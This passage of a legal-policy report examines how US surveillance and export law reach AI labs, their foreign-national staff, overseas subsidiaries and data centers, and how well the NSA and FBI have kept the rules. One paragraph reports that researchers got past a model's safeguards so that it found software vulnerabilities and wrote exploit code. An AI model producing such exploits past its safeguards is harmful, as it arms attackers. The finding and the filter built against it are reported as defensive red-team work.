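FISA also sets a lower standard for treating information about him as foreign intelligence. The information has to relate to a purpose such as national defense, but it doesn't have to be necessary to that purpose. The minimization rules don't protect his name either, so an NSA report can generally identify him. But readers could look up where he works, so if the report were really about Northlake's business, the rule against identifying a US person would seem to require analysts to leave out his name too.

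### The same engineer on a trip abroad

Tomasz flies to Warsaw for two weeks to see his family. While he is there, he is a foreigner outside the United States, so the NSA may target him without getting a judge's individual approval.

| Employee | In the United States | On a trip abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen or permanent resident | FISA Court order, with a narrow definition of a foreign agent | Attorney General's approval, based on probable cause (a court order until Title VII lapsed) |
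| Holder of a work visa | FISA Court order, with a wider definition of a foreign agent | No individual order |

The NSA still needs a foreign intelligence reason to target them. Under Section 702, where collection continues despite the lapse, the reason must fit a certification the court has approved. Goitein lists four, covering foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and certain drug trafficking. Tomasz's knowledge of Heron doesn't fit any of them. His advice to the Polish ministry probably fits one, and so might emails from a Chinese state laboratory that wants to hire him.

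Executive Order 12333 is looser because it defines foreign intelligence to include the activities of foreign persons such as Tomasz. Read literally, this would cover his work on Heron. But watching him to find out what Northlake was building would count as targeting the lab, as with the Canadian professor's email. Northlake's main protection during those two weeks is therefore the ban on reverse targeting, which is hard to enforce.

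Suppose the NSA does target Tomasz because of the ministry. His email provider must hand over messages to and from his address. They include his notes for the ministry, but also an email to his manager in Texas about a failed training run and a colleague's reply containing a temporary password for Northlake's computers. The NSA may lawfully collect all of these because Tomasz is abroad and sent or received each one.

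The minimization rules that apply to the Beijing official's email also apply here, and they protect Northlake, the manager and the colleague if they are US persons. But if nobody reviews the email about the failed training run, it could be stored for longer than Heron is on the market.

If the account is Tomasz's work address, the government would send its order to whoever runs Northlake's email. If that is Northlake itself, the lab would know that the government was watching one of its engineers and would have to keep this secret from him.

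The NSA would need no court order to hack a foreigner's own computer in Warsaw to learn about the ministry. But Tomasz's laptop belongs to Northlake and holds the lab's files. An operation to get those files would be directed against a US person and would need the Attorney General's approval. The rules are less clear when the NSA wants only the ministry's documents but has to search the lab's laptop to find them.

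When Tomasz returns to Texas, the NSA must stop targeting him under Section 702. If it doesn't notice his return and collects emails between him and his Texas colleagues, it must normally destroy those emails. It doesn't have to delete what it collected while he was in Warsaw.

### Searches to vet travelers

Tomasz's trip also exposes him to a search of information the government already has. Before 2024, the executive branch held that it could not search Section 702 data just to vet a foreigner who wanted to enter the country. A search had to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or, for the FBI, evidence of a crime, and most travelers give no reason to expect either.

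The 2024 law changed this. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires the Attorney General to adopt procedures that let officials use the data to vet any non-US person whose travel to the United States the government is processing. The search terms may not be US-person terms. If Tomasz needs a new visa before flying back to Texas, officials can search for his personal email address without any reason to suspect him, but they couldn't use the same rule to search for "Northlake". It is less clear whether they could search for his work email address, since it identifies both him and the company.

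The government collected more than 250 million internet communications under Section 702 in 2011, the last year with a published figure, and Goitein estimates that the annual number is now closer to a billion. A search for Tomasz could find messages he exchanged with a target, or messages in which targets discuss him.

Supporters of the change wanted the government to check people who enter the country, or who are entrusted with sensitive information, against what it already knows. An engineer with access to model weights is a good example of the people they had in mind. If the search revealed that a foreign intelligence service was paying Tomasz, Northlake would be very glad to know.

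But the search might show only that Chinese hackers had put Tomasz on a list of people to approach. He would have done nothing wrong, but a cautious official might delay his visa without telling him or Northlake why. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service worried about similar harm to people seeking refuge in the United States. Goitein calls these searches "suspicionless" and wants Congress to end them, partly because more searches mean more chances of retrieving Americans' messages, which in Northlake's case would include emails from its own staff.

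The vetting has probably continued despite the lapse of Title VII, as the collection has.

Rahman reports that the State Department also reviews the online presence of all H-1B applicants and instructs them to make their social media profiles public. Anyone can then read these profiles, including foreign intelligence services looking for lab employees to recruit.

### The foreign-national directive of June 2026

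On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that the company needed a license before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

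Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the ban covered the company's own foreign-national employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

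The letter didn't explain the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, and trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. None of this had to do with Anthropic's employees, and nobody has publicly suggested that a foreign national at the company had leaked or misused anything.

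The ban covered the employees because of export law. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law may treat this as an export to the foreigner's home country, known as a "deemed export". A "foreign person" is an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an entity not incorporated in the United States. These categories are close to those of surveillance law, so Anthropic had the protections given to US persons and part of its staff did not.

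Lawyers doubted the directive was lawful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented, because the department had long held that using software over the internet is not an export. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the ban also covered Canadians and Poles. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

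The legal case for the ban is stronger when it applies to lab employees than when it applies to customers. Customers see only a model's answers, but an employee who handles its weights has the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concluded that access to weights is probably a release of technology, while treating a chat as a release would be "a considerable stretch". So even if the courts rejected the ban for customers, the government might still be able to decide which foreign employees may work with a model's weights.

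On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic's foreign-national employees, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. According to Mayer Brown, the letter did not address Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Anthropic's foreign researchers therefore lost lawful access to one of the company's two newest models for two weeks and to the other for eighteen days, unless they got individual licenses. Published accounts say little about how much work this stopped. Semafor warned that the same rule at other labs could make frontier models unprofitable or even illegal to develop, because so many foreigners work on them. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported fears of a wider crackdown on foreign AI talent. A source in Bloomberg Government's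 *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* said such a blunt restriction can slow security patching and split up the teams that do it.

The directive came from the Commerce Department, and nothing published shows that the NSA asked for it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what intelligence agencies want from the labs. It shows much more clearly that some of a lab's employees can lose access to its models in an evening, even if the lab is a US person.

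### Guarding against insiders without exploiting them

The government has good reason to worry about insiders, because a foreign service that can't get through Northlake's network may find it easier to pay someone who already has access, or to threaten that person's family at home. If a Russian officer approached Tomasz in Warsaw, surveillance of the officer might be Northlake's only way of finding out.

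Employees may also take knowledge home without stealing anything. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that researchers from China once had few chances to do frontier AI work in China, but Chinese companies and universities have caught up rapidly and now attract people back. Surveillance can't do much about what a researcher remembers. Making foreign researchers feel unwelcome could worsen the problem. The Star reports that many Chinese researchers say working in the United States has become more difficult.

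Nationality, however, is a crude guide to who is dangerous. Edward Snowden was an American citizen when he leaked NSA files. The June directive would have locked out Tomasz but exempted a permanent resident who was secretly working for Beijing. A rule that two people must approve any copy of Heron's weights would guard against both of them, and Northlake could adopt it without checking anyone's nationality.

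The opposite worry is that the NSA itself could use employees like Tomasz to gain access to a lab. The agency is not allowed to target Northlake, but it may collect a good deal from Tomasz whenever he goes abroad, as long as its reason isn't about Northlake. An intelligence agency could also ask him to become a source. Northlake would then keep its own protections, including the limits on undisclosed participation in American organizations, but it would probably never know that they had applied.

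Tomasz would be in a weak position to refuse, because the government decides whether he can stay in the country. Rahman reports that the administration has proposed ending the 60-day grace period that lets foreign workers remain after losing a job. Anthropic warned investors of a related pressure in the October filing for its stock market listing, saying that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) reports that the filing did not identify any such action that had already happened. No case has come to light of an intelligence agency using a visa to get information out of an AI lab's employee.

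A security assessment would make this problem worse. Any competent assessor would ask Northlake who can reach the weights, and might ask about those people's nationalities and travel plans. The answers would help the assessor judge the risk from foreign services, but the NSA could also use them to learn which engineers it could target without an individual order, and when. The lab could reduce this risk by describing people by role instead of by name, and by agreeing in writing that the assessors won't pass personnel records to the agency's collectors. It could give traveling employees empty laptops and block access to the weights from abroad, which would also protect Tomasz against the Russian officer.

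## Foreign subsidiaries and data centers abroad

Many labs have offices, rented computers and subsidiaries overseas, as well as engineers who take files abroad for a week or two. Three facts affect how surveillance law treats the overseas operations. Where a company is incorporated determines whether it is a US person. Where its servers are affects whether FISA covers collection from them, and which foreign firms and governments can reach them. The route its data takes determines where an agency could copy it in transit.

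Northlake, the fictional Delaware lab, is still a US person if it rents servers in Norway, but a Norwegian company it sets up to rent them is not. An email between two Northlake engineers in Texas is still a domestic communication if it crosses a cable in Canada, because under the NSA's signals intelligence annex, only the locations of the sender and the intended recipients matter.

### Subsidiaries in London and Dublin

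Under NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3/Annotated DoDM 5240.01* (2022), the agency's copy of the Defense Department manual, a subsidiary incorporated abroad is not a US person even if an American corporation owns all of it. The annex also treats any organization outside the United States as foreign unless analysts have specific information to the contrary.

A branch office, unlike a subsidiary, is part of the American company. If Northlake opened an office in London without creating a British company, the office would share Northlake's US-person status. An analyst who knew only the office's address might still presume it was foreign.

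Google DeepMind is the most important case. DeepMind began in 2010 as a British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with an American research team to form Google DeepMind. Two colleagues working on the same Gemini model may therefore have employers with different legal status, one the British company and the other Google in California. An American citizen at the London office is a US person, but the British company and most of its British staff are not.

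OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish subsidiaries that deal with European customers, OpenAI Ireland Limited and Anthropic Ireland Limited, and these are not US persons either. They are probably less useful than DeepMind's London company to a spy looking for research secrets, but they may hold contracts, complaints and records of who uses the models.

The NSA would still need a foreign intelligence purpose to target one of these subsidiaries. On paper, this is easy to show, because Executive Order 12333 defines foreign intelligence to include the activities of foreign organizations, and a British company is one. But the annex bans reverse targeting, and if the NSA collected from the London company to find out what Google was doing in California, it would be targeting Google. The two companies' work is hard to separate when both contribute to the same model.

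The method of collection affects whether the parent company finds out. If the British company's email runs on Google's systems, the government would have to order Google to hand over its subsidiary's messages to collect them under Section 702. Google's lawyers would then know and could object. If the NSA collected the same messages abroad under the executive order, nobody would have to tell Google. There is no public evidence that the NSA has targeted any American lab's foreign subsidiary, and targeting a British one would risk a quarrel with the agency's closest partner.

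### Where American models run overseas

The largest overseas project is in Abu Dhabi, where the United Arab Emirates plans a 5-gigawatt campus. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from September, reports that G42, an AI firm controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave that date in late October.

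OpenAI is a customer of a data center near Narvik, Norway, that belongs to the developer Nscale. Fenstad (2026) reported in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that a builder had signed contracts for three buildings there with a combined capacity of 100 megawatts. Nscale has also formed a joint venture with the regional energy group Nordkraft to manage the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*.

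| Site | Owner or leader | Operator | Status | Are model weights there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle, under the plan announced in 2025 | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 | Not public, but necessary if OpenAI's models run there |
| Narvik, Norway | Nscale | Joint venture of Nscale and Nordkraft | Construction due to finish in 2027 | Not public, but necessary if OpenAI's models run there |
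| Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain | Amazon | Amazon | Iranian attacks damaged three in March 2026 | Not public, and depends on what customers run |

OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale also announced Stargate UK, a British project, in September 2025. An announcement is poor evidence of what runs at a site a year later. For now, DeepMind's London office is the clearer example of an American lab's exposure in Britain.

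Companies rarely disclose where they keep weights, but any site that runs a model must hold a working copy, because its servers need the weights in memory to produce answers. This is true even if the master copy stays in Texas. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every UAE government agency and business to the world's most advanced models. If those models run locally, copies of their weights will be in Abu Dhabi.

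The war with Iran has changed the Emirati plans. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the Stargate UAE site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. Four people told Reuters that the campus will now probably become a network of data centers spread across the country, and that officials are considering underground buildings and air defenses. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Several smaller sites would be harder to destroy than one large one, but connecting them would require more cables, and more equipment at the ends that somebody could tap.

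### A US company's data on a foreign server

Northlake's US-person status protects it in Norway much as it does in Texas. Except in emergencies, the NSA would need the lab's consent or the Attorney General's approval to target the lab by breaking into its rented server.

Northlake's protection does not extend to foreign companies and workers in the building, though. The company that owns the servers, the engineers who repair them and the firm that runs the network may all be foreign. If they are, the NSA may target any of them for a foreign intelligence purpose.

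G42 is a plausible target because the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, and US officials have reason to check whether it has. If the NSA collected a G42 manager's email for that purpose, and Northlake rented space in the manager's data center, the messages might include network diagrams, repair schedules, Northlake's complaints about a faulty lock and the names of everyone with a key to the server room. All of this would be incidental collection. Under the annex, the NSA must consider ways to limit US-person information that doesn't serve the purpose of the collection, but it doesn't have to stop collecting.

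The NSA could learn even more by hacking the building's computers. If it broke into a management system to read G42's files, it might find that the same system can restart Northlake's servers or install software on them. The rules would still forbid the agency from using this access to copy the weights of Northlake's model, Heron. But its hackers would know of a way into Northlake's servers that Northlake was unaware of.

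The rules are less clear about data that moves between machines. Suppose a computer in Texas automatically copies two engineers' emails to a backup server in Norway. If the engineers count as the sender and recipient, the copy is still a domestic communication, and the NSA may not intentionally collect it without special authority. If the computers count, the copy is a foreign communication, because one of them is abroad. The annex's definition of metadata recognizes communications between machines, which gives the second reading some support, but the public text doesn't settle the question.

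### MUSCULAR

On October 30, 2013, The Washington Post's *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* revealed, based on documents from Edward Snowden, that the NSA had collected data in transit between American companies' own data centers. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, jointly ran the project under the code name MUSCULAR.

Google and Yahoo kept copies of their users' data in several countries so that it would load quickly and survive the loss of any one data center. The copies traveled over private fiber-optic links. Google encrypted much of the traffic between its users and its servers but removed the encryption where the traffic entered its own network. An NSA slide marked that point, and included a smiley face, on a sketch of "Google Cloud."

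The tap was outside the United States, on a cable or switch that an unnamed telecommunications company had secretly made accessible. According to the Post, GCHQ fed the traffic into a buffer that held three to five days of data before overwriting it. NSA software unpacked Google's and Yahoo's internal data formats, and filters then selected what the agency wanted. The British operators let the NSA supply 100,000 search terms, more than twice as many as it used in PRISM, its program for obtaining users' data from American companies under Section 702.

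Iowa Public Radio quoted the Post's figure of 181,280,466 new records sent back in 30 days, or about six million a day. Some were metadata, such as who had emailed whom and when, while others contained text, audio or video. The figure counts records, not messages or people, and the Post could not tell how much of the data belonged to Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* (2013) said the project almost certainly took in American email.

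Because the NSA was collecting abroad and not targeting particular Americans, it could rely on Executive Order 12333 without a court order. The Post reported that the agency could presume that people using a foreign data link were foreigners. It also noted that in 2011 the FISA Court had found similar collection, on a much smaller scale, unlawful when the NSA did it on cables inside the United States. According to *The NSA's New SIGINT Annex*, the SIGINT annex then in force had not been significantly updated since May 1988.

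The NSA denied using the executive order to get around FISA, and denied collecting vast quantities of Americans' data in this way. Its director, Keith Alexander, said the agency did not break into the companies' servers or databases. That could be true even if the Post's story was accurate, because the story was about the links between data centers.

Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013) reported that Google's chief legal officer said the company was "outraged" that the government had apparently intercepted data from its private network. Google had already begun encrypting traffic between its data centers and had sped up the work after Snowden's first disclosures that June. In November Yahoo promised to do the same by the end of March 2014, and that April it said it had finished. Microsoft announced similar plans in December 2013.

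MUSCULAR is strong evidence that valuable information about American companies reaches the NSA despite the targeting rules. Google and Yahoo were US persons, and nobody had to suspect either of working for a foreign power. The NSA's targets were among their users, so the agency could study the companies' private networks closely enough to decode their internal formats without treating either company as a target.

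The comparison with AI labs is limited because MUSCULAR targeted messages, and its filters would probably have discarded a huge file of model weights unless someone had asked for it. A similar tap on a lab's links would threaten its internal email, code and chat logs more than its weights. The current annex, from 2021, requires the NSA to use search terms whenever practicable, but it still permits bulk collection for technical or operational reasons, and its public text does not clearly rule out another program like MUSCULAR.

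### What encryption leaves exposed

Encrypting the links defeats the simplest version of this method, because anyone who taps the cable between Northlake's sites in Texas and Norway gets unreadable data, as long as the encryption is sound and the keys are safe. The NSA can still see which machines are communicating, when, and how much they send. If several terabytes move to Norway every time Northlake releases a model, another large transfer may reveal that another release is coming.

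Data is also exposed at each end of the link. Computers normally decrypt weights before using them, so someone who controls the server in Norway may be able to copy them from its memory. Some newer chips keep data encrypted in memory and release the keys only to approved software. This makes it harder for the building's owner to steal a model, but Northlake then has to trust the chip's designer and whoever approves the software. A thief who has a system administrator's password may not need to break any encryption.

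Encryption between data centers also doesn't stop a government from compelling a provider to hand over customer messages that the provider can read.

The NSA may also store encrypted data until the agency can decrypt it. A copy of Heron's weights might be worthless by then. Records of which employees have money problems or of how Northlake checks its visitors could stay useful for much longer.

The annex lets the NSA survey signals to find enciphered communications it needs to develop its technical abilities, and to find communications that reveal weaknesses in US communications security. The NSA could, in principle, discover an unencrypted link between two of Northlake's sites and warn the lab. Surveys must be limited in scope and duration and may not take the place of sustained collection, but an agency that finds an open link has still found both a weakness and a source of intelligence.

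### When an ally does the collecting

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy made separate technical agreements with the British without coordinating with each other. President Truman created the NSA in 1952 partly to end this kind of rivalry between American services. Today the NSA has partner agencies in many countries, and none of them has to follow Executive Order 12333 when it spies for its own government.

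Section 2.12 of the order still bars the NSA from getting a partner to do what the order forbids, but how far this protects a lab depends on what the NSA would do if, for example, GCHQ could read the email of Northlake's chief executive.

- The NSA asks GCHQ to read it, or pays for the work, with no authority to target the executive itself. The rules forbid this.
- The two agencies jointly tap a cable to watch Russian hackers, and the executive's email turns up. The annex applies to the joint work, but this is incidental collection and therefore allowed.
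- GCHQ reads the email for its own reasons and offers the NSA a summary. The public rules do not clearly forbid the NSA to accept.

If the NSA accepted the summary, it would still have to follow its other rules. Under the manual, information counts as collected once the agency receives it, even if somebody volunteered it, so the limits on keeping and sharing US-person information would apply. Under the annex, partners are also expected to forward intercepted material to the NSA, whose analysts would then need a proper reason to search it for Northlake's name. These rules restrict what the NSA does with Northlake's secret, but they apply only after the secret has left the company.

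Section 2.12 would be hardest to enforce when an agency hints at what it wants. An NSA official might tell a British colleague that Northlake's next model was worrying officials in Washington, without requesting anything. If the colleague's agency then looked into Northlake and shared what it found, an investigator would have trouble proving that anyone had broken Section 2.12. Hinting is easier between long-time partners, because each side knows what the other would like to have.

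Custom also gives the labs some protection. The 1946 agreement between the American and British signals intelligence agencies covered foreign communications and didn't count the United States or the British Commonwealth as foreign. The close English-speaking allies are generally understood to avoid spying on one another's citizens without permission. But labs can't enforce this custom, and it doesn't cover the UAE, which will host some of the most valuable American computers outside the United States. American rules on surveillance by US agencies wouldn't apply to an Emirati agency that copied a lab's weights in Abu Dhabi, and the NSA might learn of the theft by watching the Emiratis.

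The NSA would then know about a serious breach at an American lab through a source it wanted to protect, as with the foreign hackers who stole Northlake's files. This time a warning could also embarrass a partner that had agreed to buy American chips and invest in American data centers.

### What Executive Order 14086 gives foreign companies

A foreign subsidiary has some protection of its own under Executive Order 14086. President Biden signed the order in October 2022, mainly to satisfy European objections to sending personal data to the United States. It applies to signals intelligence about people of any nationality. It requires collection to be necessary for a validated intelligence priority and proportionate to it, and lists the objectives that can justify collection.

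The NSA (2023) put this into an internal policy. Its staff must give priority to other sources, such as diplomatic and public ones. Whenever practicable, they must also use search terms focused on particular targets or topics. For bulk collection, the order sets a shorter list of six purposes, including protection against terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks. An operation like MUSCULAR would now have to fit within these limits, but they would not necessarily prevent it, because foreign spies and hackers use the same networks as everyone else.

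The order's provision on trade secrets is the most relevant to DeepMind's London company. It does not allow agencies to collect foreign companies' private commercial information to give American companies a commercial advantage. The NSA therefore could not take a training method from London to pass it to OpenAI. But it may collect such information to protect the national security of the United States or its allies. Officials already describe the most capable models as a matter of national security, so the exception could cover much of what a frontier lab would want to keep secret.

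The order also lets people in approved countries, including Britain and the European Union's members, complain about unlawful surveillance, first to a civil liberties official and then to a special review court inside the Justice Department. But only individuals can complain, and only about their own personal information. A company in London therefore could not complain about the loss of its research, although a researcher who worked there could complain about the collection of her email.

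## How well the agencies have kept the rules

The argument from surveillance law depends on the agencies obeying the law. Judging by the published figures, the NSA nearly always does so when it chooses targets. Its record is worse on searching the data it has collected and on reporting its mistakes to the FISA Court. The FBI has broken the search rules on a much larger scale, but that is weak evidence about the NSA, because the two agencies have different staff, systems and procedures. The FBI also has access to data from only about 3 percent of Section 702 targets, according to PCLOB.

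### Violations at the NSA

The NSA may not use Section 702 to intentionally collect messages sent entirely within the United States. In 2011 it told the court that its taps on internet cables collected messages in bundles, such as all the messages listed when someone opens an inbox. If one message in a bundle mentioned a target, the agency got them all. Judge John Bates estimated from a sample that the taps collected as many as 56,000 purely domestic messages a year. He ruled that how the NSA handled the bundles violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The agency then agreed to set the riskiest bundles apart and delete them sooner, and it later erased its older cable data. Bates also complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted to substantially misdescribing a major collection program.

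In an internal audit that Snowden leaked and the Washington Post published in August 2013, the NSA counted 2,776 incidents of unauthorized collection, storage, searching or sharing in the year to March 2012. The incidents fell under both FISA and Executive Order 12333. Many involved foreign targets who had entered the United States without the NSA noticing, and others came from typing errors or badly designed searches. The audit covered only Fort Meade and other offices around Washington. It included no remedies, though the rules normally required the agency to delete what it had wrongly collected. The NSA's compliance director, John DeLong, pointed out that analysts ran about 20 million searches a month. This comparison favors the agency, since many of the incidents weren't searches.

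The most serious criticism of the NSA's honesty came in 2017. After Bates's ruling, analysts could no longer use US-person terms to search the data from the cable taps, but some still did, often because searches included that data unless they remembered to exclude it. The NSA's own reviewers knew about the problem when government lawyers appeared in court on October 4, 2016, but the government did not report it until October 24. The court blamed an institutional "lack of candor", according to POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules*. The NSA estimated that about 85 percent of a certain group of searches for Americans, made with one tool over six months, had broken the rules. In response, the agency stopped collecting messages that were about a target but not to or from one in 2017, and it deleted much of its older cable data.

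A 2021 report by the NSA's inspector general examined searches from two months of early 2019 and found that analysts had used US-person terms that the agency's general counsel had not approved. In one case, an analyst ran unapproved searches every day for several weeks and then reported the mistake. In another, an auditor found that an analyst had searched outside the approved dates. POGO, a watchdog group, had to sue to get the report, and the NSA redacted the total number of violations. The inspector general blamed the violations on the NSA not having finished a system to block improper searches before they ran, more than five years after the agency had promised reforms. The NSA appears to have carried out the report's 13 recommendations, since the inspector general no longer lists them as open.

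The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (March 2025) describes two more problems. The first involves an NSA system that lets analysts search Section 702 data for accounts the agency is watching under Executive Order 12333. Nobody had to confirm that these searches met the Section 702 standard, even though the executive order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. If the NSA had been watching Tomasz, Northlake's Polish engineer, under the order during his trip to Warsaw, it could have used his address to search the Section 702 data. The government said that internal policies made the two definitions match in practice, and that suspending the searches would "significantly degrade" the NSA's reporting. The court was not fully persuaded and ordered a better explanation. It did not say how many searches there were.

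The second problem was late reporting. When the NSA learns that a target is in the United States or is a US person, it must stop collecting and notify the Justice Department and ODNI within five business days. After the agency moved to a new reporting system in August 2024, late notices rose from 63 in three months to 889 in the next three. They involved about 231 targets, and the average delay was about 11 business days. In 61 of the 889 cases, the NSA had found that the target was a US person. The government said the new system had delayed only the notices and had not caused more mistaken targeting. The court ordered further reports.

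These violations mostly look like carelessness or poor system design. The court learned about several of them late, and usually from the agency that had committed them.

### Violations at the FBI

The FBI's best-known failure was improperly searching Section 702 data more than 278,000 times, mostly in 2020 and early 2021. The searches became public in May 2023, when the government released a FISA Court opinion from the year before. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), the FBI's improper searches over the years have covered protesters across the political spectrum, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

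Poor software design was a major cause of the violations. FBI staff often searched several databases at once, and the system included Section 702 data unless they opted out. They could also run many names as a single batch, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. In 2021 the FBI changed the default and began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more terms. The 2024 law that renewed Section 702 made the new default permanent. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every US-person search in advance, and required the Justice Department to audit each one afterward.

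The March 2025 opinion also describes the FBI's failure to delete data on time. The FBI, like the NSA, can normally keep unreviewed Section 702 data for only five years. Because of a coding error in a November 2020 software update, the FBI kept about 72.4 million items too long, including some it had collected under other parts of FISA. Staff opened 130,514 of these after the deletion date and passed on information from them 193 times. The FBI has since deleted all but 380 items, which it was holding for lawsuits or while it recalled reports.

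This error is a warning for AI labs, because an agency can miss a deletion date even when nobody there wants a lab's secrets. If an agency held an old intercept describing a lab's network, a similar bug could keep it readable for years.

### The filter tools

The FBI's other problem in the March 2025 opinion involved a tool for filtering search results. Suppose an agent searched for a foreign hacker's account and got 4,000 messages. The tool could list everyone who had corresponded with the hacker, sometimes with a message count next to each name. The agent could pick an engineer at Northlake and see only that engineer's messages with the hacker.

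The FBI treated choosing a name in the filter as sorting the results of a search it had already justified. Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter during a visit to a field office in August 2024, and in February 2025 they concluded that choosing a name started a new search. If the name belonged to an American, the agent should have obtained approval and written down a reason, but the tool didn't prompt agents to do either. It had been available since 2014 and did not record each use, so nobody can say how many such searches the FBI ran. The FBI switched it off, changed it to log each search and prompt for a reason, and put it back into service.

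PCLOB's staff think the harm was probably minimal, since the agent could nearly always have found the same messages by scrolling through the first set of results. The Justice Department thought most, though not necessarily all, of the filtered searches would have met the standard. Both points are reasonable, but the search rules exist largely because picking one American's messages out of thousands is more intrusive than leaving them among the rest. Without records, neither agency can show that the searches were proper.

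A year later, the problem turned out to be wider. On March 17, 2026, the court approved another year of Section 702 surveillance in a still-classified ruling. The judge raised concerns about filter tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to a person quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*. The New York Times reported that the court had ordered the agencies to redesign the tools. Citing press reports, the Brennan Center adds that the CIA also used them and that the Justice Department seems to have approved the FBI's newer filter.

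If these reports are right, the ruling is a reason to trust the NSA's figures in particular less, because its count of US-person searches for 2025 is too low by an unknown amount. The ruling does not show that anyone used the tools for improper searches. In its unclassified talking points, the government said only that its approach "could present deficiencies". The White House had until April 16 to appeal the ruling or correct the approach. While the ruling is secret, outsiders can't check whether the agencies have fixed the tools.

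Senator Ron Wyden, who has read the court's opinion, is much more critical of the agencies' compliance. In a June letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) wrote that the court had described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and he left the details to a classified letter for senators. He was trying to win votes for changes to Section 702 at the time, but inventing the abuses would have been risky because other senators could check the classified letter.

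### The agencies' side

The agencies' defenders have good evidence of improvement. PCLOB reports that 98.5 percent of the FBI's US-person searches followed the rules in the first seven months after the 2024 law. Over the full first year, the figure was 98.66 percent. Some of the violations were procedural, and 99.3 percent of the searches had a proper reason. The government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) puts the compliance rate at 98.9 percent. The number of US-person terms the FBI searched for also fell by about 87 percent from 2023 to 2025.

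Independent reviewers broadly agree that the FBI's compliance has improved. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the FBI no longer appeared to be running improper searches on the scale of a few years earlier. The FISA Court was more cautious, writing that the FBI "seems to be improving". A 2026 post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, cited the PCLOB report to argue for renewing Section 702.

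From June 2021 to November 2024, the NSA's compliance rate for targeting never fell below 99.82 percent, and PCLOB's staff conclude that the agency overwhelmingly avoids targeting US persons even by mistake. These findings are the best evidence that the NSA isn't routinely targeting American labs under Section 702.

### What the rates leave out

Each of these figures covers only part of what an agency does with information about Americans.

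| Published figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NSA targeting: at least 99.82 percent | Targeting incidents, compared with the average number of accounts under collection | Improper searches, late deletion, and everything under Executive Order 12333 |
| FBI searches: 98.66 percent | Searches that the FBI itself labeled as US-person searches | Mislabeled searches and unrecorded uses of filters |
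| FBI total: 7,413 in 2025 | Different US-person terms | Repeat searches for the same term and unrecorded uses of filters |
| NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center total: 7,724 in 2025 | US-person terms approved or used | How often analysts ran each term, the NSA's searches of metadata alone, and unrecorded uses of filters |

The NSA's targeting compliance rate is based on the number of incidents in a period divided by the average number of email addresses, phone numbers and similar accounts the agency was collecting from. With 350,000 accounts, 630 incidents would be 0.18 percent, giving a compliance rate of 99.82 percent. This is not the share of targets who were lawfully targeted. The rate also gives every incident equal weight, whether it involves collecting from an American or late paperwork.

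The NSA does not seem to publish a comparable rate for its US-person searches. PCLOB's staff describe it as high without giving a percentage. In the latest period with public data, June to November 2022, the number of improper NSA searches rose by 7.7 percent, according to POGO. Without the starting number, an outsider can't tell how many more improper searches there were.

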